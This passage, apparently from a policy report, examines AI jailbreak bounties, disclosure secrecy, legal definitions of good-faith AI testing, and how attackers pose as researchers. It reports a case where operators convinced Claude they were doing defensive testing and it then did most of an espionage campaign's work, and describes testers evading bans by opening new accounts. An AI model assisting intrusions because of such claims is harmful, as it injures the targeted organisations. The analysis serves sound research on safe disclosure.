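Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects to what NDAs ask of testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote her asking why anyone would sign one just to tell an organization "what's wrong with them," perhaps for no pay. A bounty tester who signs one gives up the right to speak before knowing whether the company will accept the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite legal scholars who found that the spread of NDAs in ordinary bug bounties had begun to erode coordinated disclosure.

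The companies' best reply is that a biological bounty differs from an ordinary bug report. The tester gets permission to make requests that the usual terms forbid, and may get access to unreleased defenses and confidential test questions. The work could produce information that helps someone build a weapon, and that information would stay dangerous after the company fixed its model. A company can reasonably ask for a binding promise of confidentiality before it helps a stranger look for such material, and people who dislike the terms don't have to join.

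This is a good argument for having an NDA, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept part of it. They would let NDAs cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but with exceptions that let testers describe a flaw in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and warn governments and other affected developers. The companies' reply gives little reason to refuse those exceptions. A tester could say that they broke a model's biological safeguards in March and that the developer fixed the problem in April without revealing weapon instructions or a working prompt.

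### Secrecy until a fix, or for good

The dispute is partly about two policies, one that keeps a finding secret until the developer has had time to fix it and another that keeps it secret permanently unless the developer agrees to release it.

Google's general policy favors secrecy until a flaw is fixed. Brown and Jaycox wrote that "we buy bugs, not silence," and that Google asks for reasonable notice but does not try to control which issues researchers disclose or how. Google pays no rewards for jailbreaks, however, so someone who finds one can't earn anything by waiting to disclose it. Anthropic's biology bounty calls for permanent secrecy, but its open program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 calls for secrecy only until a fix.

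The need for time to repair a flaw supports secrecy only until the repair is in place. The need to protect an unreleased filter supports it at most until the company has released the filter and fixed the flaws that testers found. Fear of copycats also weakens after a fix, although it remains reasonable while the same technique works on other models. The difficulty of telling testers from attackers concerns who may test, so it doesn't support temporary or permanent secrecy. Once a company has vetted and admitted a tester, it can't cite that difficulty as a reason for them to stay silent about a resolved flaw.

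A better argument for permanent secrecy is that a "resolved" jailbreak may work again later. OpenAI retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure its defenses still covered them. An attacker could also adapt a published prompt, or try it on an open-weight model that nobody can recall. These are reasons to withhold the working prompt for a long time, perhaps forever. Detailed instructions for a biological weapon should stay secret whatever happens to the model. But a company can keep both secret and still let the tester disclose that the flaw existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took.

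## Why good-faith AI research is hard to define

A company that wants to protect testers but not attackers has to say which testing counts as good faith. The usual starting point is a definition that the U.S. Department of Justice adopted for conventional security research in May 2022. In *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, the department directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, against people who meet that definition.

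Under the definition, the tester must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or online service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner isn't acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

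Under the Justice Department's revised charging policy, prosecutors have to consider both what a person did and what they intended, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). Jones Day's alert *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) warned that the line between legitimate and unlawful activity was still unclear. The policy does not affect civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a company can still sue a tester whom prosecutors would not charge.

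HackerOne uses the same definition, almost word for word, in its safe harbor for security research. A temporary exemption in US copyright law covers similar research, but only on devices the tester acquired lawfully or has permission to test. Anthropic's disclosure policy, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, is stricter. Finding a vulnerability must be the tester's "sole purpose," and testers must do only what is "minimally required" to prove it exists and coordinate with Anthropic on timing before going public.

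### Purpose, manner and use in AI testing

The purpose test is a problem because many AI flaws are not security flaws. Researchers also test models for discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language and copyright infringement. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy write that such work is not necessarily a "security" or "safety" activity, so existing legal protections may not cover it. A jailbreak fits the definition more easily than a finding that a model rates tenants differently by race, because the jailbreak defeats a safeguard.

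Replacing "security" with a broader word makes the definition too broad. Researchers who asked the US Copyright Office for protection in 2024 proposed "trustworthiness," which would cover bias, harmful outputs and much else. Two licensing bodies for DVD and Blu-ray copy protection objected that such broad purposes were "effectively without any limit at all." Their objection was reasonable, because anyone who asks a chatbot a hard question and checks the answer could claim to be testing its trustworthiness.

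The word "solely" in the definition is also hard to apply, because academics want publications and bounty hunters want money. HackerOne applies the definition to programs that pay for reports, so wanting to be paid can't by itself rule out good faith.

The manner test assumes that a tester can prove a flaw without causing the harm it makes possible. That is often possible in conventional security, where someone who gets into a customer database can stop after one record. With a language model, the harmful text may be the only proof that a safeguard failed, so the tester has to produce it. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends mostly on what the tester does with the text. In papers that the Copyright Office reviewed, researchers reduced the risk by withholding outputs, shortening them or printing only a few examples.

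A company would also have difficulty applying Anthropic's minimal-proof rule to model behavior. The DEF CON judges most valued evidence of systematic failure, but gathering it may take hundreds of harmful answers, and a tester who collects that many looks less restrained.

The test for how results are used covers the safety of a service and its users, but AI systems also affect people who never use them. For example, a landlord's screening model can reject a tenant who never uses it. A researcher who exposes bias in the model could argue that fixing it makes the service safer, though that stretches the meaning of "safer." Publishing a finding can pass this test because a warning may protect users, and the Justice Department's definition sets no timetable for publication.

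The definition also starts from "accessing a computer," but much AI testing involves no unusual access. The tester has an ordinary account and types prompts into the box the company provides. The Justice Department says it focuses on people who had no permission to use a computer at all, or who knowingly entered a part that was off limits to them, such as other users' email. Breaking an access restriction in the terms of service is not enough by itself for federal charges. Someone who only types prompts may therefore have little need for the good-faith policy, at least under this law, though the company can still close their account.

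Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop in January 2026 that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." HackerOne had pushed the department for guidance on AI, and the department had said it was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. Cohen said that without guidance from the department, the industry had to do the groundwork itself.

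### The 2024 copyright decision

The most detailed official analysis of AI testing comes from copyright law. Every three years, the U.S. Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201, the rule against breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. The office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a petition from Jonathan Weiss, who asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to research their biases.

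HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and the company OpenPolicy supported the petition and asked to extend it to other undesirable outputs, including sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics, including several who wrote the 2024 safe harbor proposal, joined them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness.

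Software and entertainment groups opposed the exemption. They said it could cover any device containing AI, that the technology was too new, and that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' terms of service. A lawyer for one group told the hearing that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability."

The Office largely accepted the point about terms of service. It called the research valuable and thought it was probably lawful use of any copyrighted material involved, but it recommended refusing the exemption because section 1201 was not what stood in the researchers' way. It considered three things that testers do on hosted systems:

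- Opening a new account after a ban is probably not circumvention, because the tester logs in with valid credentials. Most district courts that have considered the question agree. Hacking the login system would be different.
- Working around limits on how fast a user may send requests probably isn't circumvention either. Such a limit requires users to hold back, whereas the law protects measures that require them to supply something, such as a password, to gain access.
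- A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the Office saw no evidence that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. The safeguards also don't control access to a work in the sense the law requires, since countless other prompts get through.

The Office added that it was not approving the practice of opening new accounts, only placing it outside section 1201.

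The Copyright Office was skeptical that fear of section 1201 had stopped anyone. The researchers had cited a jailbreak study that left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The Office accepted that the suspensions had limited the study but found no sign that copyright law had. It reached the same conclusion about Reid Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney. He opened two more accounts after his bans and completed the project, and the Office found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201. The Office did not require examples of threatened lawsuits, but it considered the lack of any concrete example of abandoned research significant.

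This is a fair criticism of the evidence that researchers fear legal action, and it strengthens the case for a technical safe harbor. The Office quoted the 2024 safe harbor proposal on why legal protection alone is not enough.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with the Office about new accounts and request limits. But it thought a tester could violate section 1201 by using a jailbreak prompt to obtain hidden instructions that the developer had trained the model not to reveal. The agency also believed the researchers who described a chilling effect, and it favored an exemption.

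Geiger and Chopra, whose side had asked the Office to clarify the law, called the reasoning good news. If a company threatens a tester under section 1201 for using these techniques, the tester can now point to the Office's analysis. But they stressed that the Office gave no exemption and that its reasoning does not cover someone who breaks encryption to study an AI system for non-security reasons. The anti-hacking law also still applies.

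The Office also declined to read the existing security exemption as covering some trustworthiness research. It had significant reservations about letting people bypass controls on servers they have no legal right to use, partly because of possible abuse and partly because heavy use of a model costs its operator money. It also worried that an unnecessary exemption would imply that similar research outside it was illegal. It suggested that Congress might wish to act and invited researchers to return with better evidence in the next round, due in 2027.

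### HackerOne's two safe harbors

HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced in January 2026, avoids the word "security." It covers tests of a model's behavior, including tests for unintended outputs, ways around safety measures and robustness problems. HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, from 2022, covers conventional research on websites, software and infrastructure. A company can adopt either or both.

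The company that runs the program grants the protection, and HackerOne supplies the wording. New programs get the security version by default, but a company has to opt in to the AI version, and after that only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. According to HackerOne, a company that adopts the AI version treats good-faith research as authorized, takes no legal action over it, grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim.

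A company's AI safe harbor promise covers only AI systems that it owns or controls. A bank could authorize tests of its customer service chatbot, but if the chatbot runs on another developer's model, the bank can't waive that developer's terms. Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't change which systems a company's program lets people test, so a company could display the safe harbor badge while excluding its most important model.

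Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and if the company and the tester can't agree, they should look to best practices. A company may not withdraw safe harbor protection retroactively, but if there is clear evidence of bad faith, HackerOne considers that the protection never applied. A company that suspects a tester of bad faith can therefore claim that the tester was never protected, and the guidance names no outside judge to settle the dispute. This matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because AI testers have fewer established practices to appeal to.

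### State laws on frontier models

State legislators have written bills about AI and cyberattacks without defining good-faith research. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors, reviewed ten bills in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The review focused mainly on researchers who use an advanced model to test another system, such as a company network. None of the bills regulates these researchers or makes them liable, but none gives them a safe harbor either.

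The bills instead require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks. A Michigan bill counts among these any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" that causes more than a certain amount of damage, and it doesn't distinguish an attacker from someone with permission to test the system. California's law and several similar measures cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. They leave out most work directed by a person, but may still cover an automated scanner that a tester has permission to run.

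Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that also damages the integrity or availability of data or a system. An authorized test is therefore not a cyberattack. Jailbreaking a chatbot only to get forbidden text probably isn't one either, since the text alone does not damage data or make a system unavailable. But the definition only limits what developers must plan for, so it does not stop a developer from treating the test as misuse and closing the account.

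Disclose.io fears that these duties will give developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests from security researchers. It presents this as an inference and doesn't show that any law has yet caused a refusal. A strong objection is that most of the measures apply only to events that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and that developers were refusing such requests before legislators wrote the bills. Disclose.io replies that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to such an event, even in ordinary work.

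### Output that is illegal to create

Good faith may not be a legal defense for some tests. In the United Kingdom it is a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material, including images made entirely by AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that developers and child protection groups therefore can't directly test whether a model will produce such material. Most companies have instead relied on indirect and imperfect methods. The UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as legally blocked from testing, or facing significant legal risk if they try.

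In November 2025 the government proposed a defense for authorized testers, which Lord Hanson of Flint presented to the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill covered only tests of image generators built for child abuse. The new version also covered other technology and other illegal material, including extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent.

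The proposal became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets a minister create defenses for people the government has authorized to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material or was built or adapted to do so. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees, suspend an authorization, and make it an offense, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions.

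The section came into force on June 29, 2026, but nobody can rely on its new defense until the minister makes regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then authorizes particular testers. AISI expects the government to authorize a small number of organizations. UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and reports abuse images online. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult experts on conditions that would keep the material from leaking and protect testers' well-being.

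The same Act makes it an offense to make, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In late August 2026, the official text still listed that offense as not in force. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the testing defense could let approved organizations possess such generators to find out what they can do.

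Parliament has avoided defining good faith by having the government approve testers in advance. That makes sense for material this harmful, because a test can create the images the law is meant to prevent. But an independent tester without authorization gets no protection, however careful they are.

Testers also can't assume the rules are the same in other countries. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes a legal divide between the United States and Britain over AI-generated child abuse images. A researcher working with colleagues in both countries would need legal advice in each before testing for such material.

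### Three borderline cases

Suppose a tester in a paid bounty program finds a jailbreak and publishes it before the agreed date. The payment doesn't count against them, and the testing was authorized. If they published to warn users, they could argue that they used the finding to improve safety, so the Justice Department's definition might still cover them. But they have probably broken their contract. HackerOne's safe harbor also refers to "ethical disclosure," and the company could argue that publishing early was unethical. The tester might reply that the company had stopped responding, and the answer would then depend on the program's disclosure deadline. A tester who demanded more money in return for silence would clearly not be acting in good faith, because that is extortion.

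A hobbyist who gets a chatbot to say something forbidden and posts screenshots for fun fails the purpose test, because they weren't testing solely to find or fix a flaw. Yet they may have broken neither of the US laws that testers worry about, and they mainly risk losing their account. The Justice Department does not consider a breach of terms of service enough for criminal charges, and the Copyright Office thinks jailbreak prompts probably fall outside section 1201.

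If the same person posts the same screenshots to warn other users, the purpose test gives a different result, even though the company sees identical prompts and posts. People who abuse the research label can exploit this. A company could instead judge conduct by checking whether the screenshots reveal a working technique or dangerous instructions, and whether the person reported the flaw first. However, the hobbyist may not know that there is anywhere to report it.

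An academic who keeps hazardous outputs has the clearest research purpose of the three, but the manner test is difficult. Other researchers may need the outputs to check the study, but every stored copy could leak. Storing them securely, limiting who can read them and deleting what the study no longer needs would be evidence of good faith. The standard definition doesn't specify how long a tester may keep such material or who may see it, so the academic would be wise to follow HackerOne's advice and settle borderline questions with the company before starting. In the UK, the company can't give permission to keep child abuse images, and storing them carefully doesn't make possession lawful.

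## Whether attackers can hide behind a claim of good faith

If good faith is hard to define, attackers may be able to fake it. An attacker can tell the model they are a tester to get it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or tell the company the same thing to stop it from closing their account. They can also claim good faith in court after being caught.

A safe harbor is a company's promise to a person, so it doesn't help someone who is only lying to the model. A technical safe harbor could help an attacker keep an account, and a legal one could help an attacker in court.

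### Lying to the model

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got help from Anthropic's AI model, Claude, by saying they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convincing it that it was taking part in defensive testing. They used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. According to the report, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

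The operators started the campaign with a lie, but their sustained activity eventually exposed it. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that the operators ever asked it to treat them as researchers. A safe harbor would not have covered them anyway, because Anthropic can authorize tests of its own systems but not break-ins at 30 other organizations.

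So the campaign is good evidence that attackers pose as testers, but it gives little reason to oppose safe harbors. It is a better argument against letting a model relax its refusals for anyone who claims to work in security.

### Lying to the company

If a technical safe harbor had required Anthropic to investigate before suspending accounts, these operators could have gained time by claiming to be testers. At the campaign's peak they ran several operations per second, so even one extra day would have been valuable.

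Anthropic might not have quickly recognized that the claim was false. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill and the number of attack techniques were only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28 and 0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The 2025 spying campaign scored 100, yet dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques.

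Users' actions inside a victim's network were a better warning sign. The 54 users who had Claude help them move from one machine to another averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Someone testing Claude's safeguards has no reason to do this on a stranger's network, so a company may learn more from where an account is active than from what its owner says. But Anthropic had already judged all 832 accounts malicious, so the study can't show how often honest testers look the same. Guru and colleagues also don't report the most relevant figure, which is how many of the account holders had claimed to be researchers.

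Some attackers don't need to lie to the company, because they use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. Activity on a stolen key appears under the real owner's name. An attacker with more stolen keys gains little by contesting the suspension of one account, though an attacker without them might still try.

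### Pleading good faith afterwards

In 2016 two hackers copied personal data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign non-disclosure agreements, which made the theft look like research. Even so, both hackers later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit extortion, and a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, over the cover-up. Calling the theft research had been useful to Uber as well as to the hackers, which is a reason not to let the company and the tester decide between themselves what counts as research.

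Anthropic found a more recent overlap between bounties and crime among suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One attacker claimed to have collected HackerOne bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also infiltrated and extorted. The claim may be false, but it illustrates why a safe harbor should protect a particular test rather than the person who ran it, so that an honest bug report doesn't excuse a later theft.

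The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research already excludes extortion, so a legal safe harbor that follows it would not protect extortionists. A defendant could still claim good faith, but could do that without a safe harbor too. Cases are harder to judge when nobody has demanded money and the two sides disagree about what the tester did.

### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staffers of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the test took place under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program. The test was a conventional intrusion, not a jailbreak of Claude. The agents exploited other companies' software that Anthropic used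 for tasks such as sales and administration. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

Anthropic and the AI startup Cathedral disagree about how Cathedral behaved when it broke into Anthropic's systems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of *The Washington Post*'s reporting. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contact details and basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the program's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data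 to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice. It had reported the findings through the program and told the software vendors, whom it did not name publicly.

The two sides also describe the timing differently. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent days trying to break into its own software before turning to the outside business software. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that "we shut off their access the same day." Both versions could be true if Cathedral started counting its 12 hours when the agents turned to the business software.

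Cathedral's motive would be hard to judge even if both sides cooperated fully. People familiar with the matter told the *Post* that it wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading US AI developers. Cathedral also sells security tools, has contracts with three federal agencies and has investors who value it at $1.4 billion, so it stood to gain from the publicity. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but an important finding doesn't show that the researchers followed the rules.

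Questions about conduct are easier to answer, such as whether the program's rules allowed tests of suppliers' software, which records the agents opened, and whether Cathedral reported all of them. Access logs and the program's terms would probably settle most of these questions. But Anthropic, which is making the complaint, holds its own logs, so outsiders have no good way to check either account. No public evidence shows that Cathedral was an attacker posing as a researcher.

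### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company flags 10,000 accounts for suspicious activity, 500 owned by researchers and 9,500 by attackers. All of the researchers and half of the attackers claim good faith, so only 500 of the 5,250 claims, or 9.5%, are true. If the company believed every claim, it would leave 4,750 attackers' accounts open.

If the company checks each claim, and the check passes 90% of researchers and 2% of impostors, then 450 researchers and 95 impostors get through. About 83% of the people who pass are researchers, but 50 researchers are shut out. The check works this well because a researcher is 45 times as likely to pass as an impostor, which more than offsets there being 9.5 impostors for every researcher at the start.

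The result depends heavily on how well the check works and on who is willing to take it:

| Assumption | Researchers who pass | Impostors who pass | Share of passes that are researchers | Researchers shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 500 | 4,750 | 9.5% | 0 |
| Check passes 90% of researchers and 2% of impostors | 450 | 95 | 83% | 50 |
| Same check, but it passes 10% of impostors | 450 | 475 | 49% | 50 |
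| Original check, but 100 researchers refuse to give their names | 360 | 95 | 79% | 140 |

If impostors get better at passing, the check soon loses most of its value. Attackers may also claim good faith more often once they learn it can work. If all 9,500 did, 190 would pass the original check, and researchers would make up 70% of those who passed.

The last row matters most for independent testers. When 100 researchers refuse to identify themselves, the share of honest people among those who pass falls only from 83% to 79%, but the number of researchers shut out almost triples. A company would miss this increase if it tracked only how many impostors got through.

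### Screening and what it costs testers

A company can avoid judging motive by setting conditions on conduct. It could require testers to use their own accounts, stay out of other people's systems, stop once they have proved the flaw, report it promptly and demand no money beyond a published bounty. Under these conditions, the operators of the 2025 campaign would have lost any protection when they first broke into someone else's system. A tester can meet all of the conditions anonymously.

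Conduct rules work less well when the answer itself is dangerous, because an attacker can follow every rule on the company's platform and misuse the answer elsewhere.

Registering testers before they start gives the company a record that predates any dispute. It would make a false claim of good faith riskier, since an attacker would have to draw attention to an account in advance, and someone who first mentioned research after a ban would be less credible. Testers could register under a pseudonym if they kept the same one throughout. But the company would still know which accounts belonged to testers, and could watch them more closely or treat them differently. People who find a flaw by accident won't have registered, so a fair rule would also protect anyone who reports a flaw within a few days of finding it.

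An independent reviewer could help in disputes like Cathedral's by examining both sides' records, and could learn a tester's name without passing it to the company. This would suit unaffiliated testers, who have little leverage, though anonymous testers would have to trust the reviewer with their identity. The company would also have to agree to share its logs, and a tester might spend weeks without an account while waiting for a decision.

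Companies have gone furthest with vetted access, in which they check people before giving them a model that refuses fewer requests. Anthropic reorganized its program into three tiers in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The Defense tier covers work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins. The Red Team tier adds authorized attacks on systems. The Specialized tier is for organizations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets these organizations together with the US government.

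Individuals can apply only for the Defense tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says they need a government photo ID and a paid plan, must let the company retain data from their use, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

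Anthropic's program does not admit anonymous testers, but approval can be quick for researchers willing to use their own names. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) published a first-person account by a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, though this was one person under an earlier version of the program.

The Red Team tier is also out of reach for a skilled person working alone. A small testing firm without a recognized credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent document or client reference as evidence of its work. An earlier October version of the same page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, listed reasons an organization might not get access, including its legal environment, the risk that someone could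 compel it to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A careful tester could fail on any of these without having done anything wrong.

Vetting also creates access that attackers want to steal. Anthropic found criminals trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days with the stated goal of getting a pre-release Claude model, but did not get one. Anthropic can reasonably ask vetted users for strong account security, but a volunteer will find the requirements harder to meet than a company with an IT department.

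The program is meant for using Claude in security work, such as examining a company's network, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full. Even a researcher who passes the identity check has no promise that Anthropic will tolerate attempts to break Claude's own safeguards.

A rule that removes protection from anyone who extorts money or steals data places very little burden on honest testers, whether or not they are anonymous. The rule needs to specify how much data a tester may view to prove a flaw. Otherwise a company could call any access theft, and a tester who had opened one record could lose protection. The rule can't prevent theft and only stops thieves from using the safe harbor afterwards.

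### How much of the objection survives

The harm from a false claim depends on what the impostor gets. Someone who abuses a technical safe harbor keeps an ordinary account with the ordinary filters on, while someone who cheats their way through vetting gets a model with fewer safeguards. In the invented example, 95 impostors in a safe harbor would get more time to look for jailbreaks, but 95 impostors with vetted access would already have some of what a jailbreak would give them. Companies therefore have a much better case for demanding names before they relax a model's filters than before they promise not to sue.

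The objection is weak against a legal safe harbor with clear limits on conduct. Such a safe harbor doesn't protect an attacker who steals data or demands money, and an attacker who stays within the limits does the company little harm that a lawsuit could repair. The objection is stronger against a technical safe harbor, because the company has to act before it knows who is telling the truth. The 2024 safe harbor proposal deals with most of this problem by having the company suspend the account first and restore it after an appeal. An honest tester then loses a few days of work, as long as the company hears the appeal promptly.

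The objection that attackers can claim good faith remains serious for tests that seek instructions for causing biological or similarly serious harm, because an impostor could use the instructions where the company can't see. It is reasonable to insist on knowing who these testers are before they start, even though this excludes some good ones. But an anonymous user who finds such a flaw by accident has already seen the answer, and threatening to punish them would only make them less likely to report it.

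## Whether publishing a jailbreak leads to misuse

An honest tester can also help attackers by accident, by publishing a jailbreak that one of them then uses. For the publication to be the cause of that misuse, four things have to be true of the attacker:

- They see the publication, or something based on it.
- They could not have found an equally good method without it.
- They use the method before the developer fixes it.
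- The model's answers give them real uplift, meaning help beyond what other tools and sources already allow.

If any of these four conditions is false for a particular attacker, publication made little difference to what they did. But a popular post may reach thousands of people, and only one of them has to meet all four for publication to lead to misuse. Publication can also prevent misuse if it gets the developer to fix the flaw sooner. No public study seems to have measured either effect for jailbreaks, but software researchers have studied the same trade-off for more than twenty years.

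### What disclosure did to software flaws

Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang of Carnegie Mellon University did much of the early work. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to test whether disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. They estimated that disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly 2.5. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, disclosure would raise it to almost 2.5% and cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

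The group studied attackers using honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attempts to break in. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) compared attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch and public flaws with one. Patched flaws drew the most attacks on average. After adjusting for the passage of time, the researchers found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, while patching a secret one led to a spike that then faded. The spike probably occurred because attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw, and many users are slow to install it. In a 2004 paper, the group had found that disclosure itself increased attacks.

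Disclosure sped up repairs but could also attract attackers. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models mathematically how long an embargo should last. A vendor doesn't bear all the losses when attackers hit its customers, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society. A body like CERT/CC can correct this by setting a shorter embargo than the vendor would choose. The argument depends on the vendor being able to respond to a deadline, so it is weaker for a flaw that nobody knows how to fix.

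In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that finding and disclosing software flaws was worthwhile. A flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it, but once a researcher discloses it, attackers can use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Disclosure is still worthwhile if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, or if each repair noticeably reduces the number of flaws left. Rescorla looked at the records for four operating systems and could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate, as they would if repairs barely reduced the number remaining.

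In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years and found that reports of flaws in its original code did become less frequent. Rescorla's doubt may therefore apply to some products but not others. It is serious for jailbreaks, because a model may have an unlimited number of them, so fixing one may do little to stop an attacker from finding another. But if jailbreaks are that plentiful, an attacker also gains less from reading about one.

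A more recent figure makes publication look fairly safe, since most public flaws never lead to a known attack. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck puts the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%.

That 1.4% should not be applied to jailbreaks, because it covers every recorded vulnerability, including many that are hard to exploit or of no interest to criminals, and it misses attacks that nobody noticed. The Windows flaws leaked by Nightmare Eclipse are closer to what people fear from a published jailbreak, because the leaks included working attack code and no patch was available. Attackers used three of the first six. Six flaws chosen by one angry researcher are a poor basis for a general rate, but they suggest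 that the risk depends far more on what a publication contains than on whether a flaw is published at all.

### Where the software comparison breaks down

An ordinary vulnerability notice identifies a product and describes the bug, but an attacker still has to work out how to exploit it. Someone who reads a complete jailbreak may need no technical skill to try it. In this respect, the honeypot studies probably understate how soon after publication people could start misusing a jailbreak.

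Repairs also work differently for hosted models, in ways that favor publication. A hosted model has no customers who are slow to install a patch, and outsiders can't download the new filter and study it to learn what the old one missed. Any spike like the one Arora and colleagues saw after patches for secret flaws should therefore be smaller. A developer that sees a published jailbreak can also start blocking it immediately, without waiting for a report.

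The fix may not hold, however, as David Kuszmar found with ChatGPT. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model never get a fix, so they always meet the third condition, use before a fix.

Unlike a software exploit, which gives an attacker access to a victim's computer, a jailbreak gives them an answer. How much harm they can do with it depends on what information the model can provide, what other sources they could have consulted and whether they can act on the answer. Researchers can count attacks on a honeypot, a decoy computer system, but no decoy or developer's log records what someone does with an answer.

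### Boko Haram

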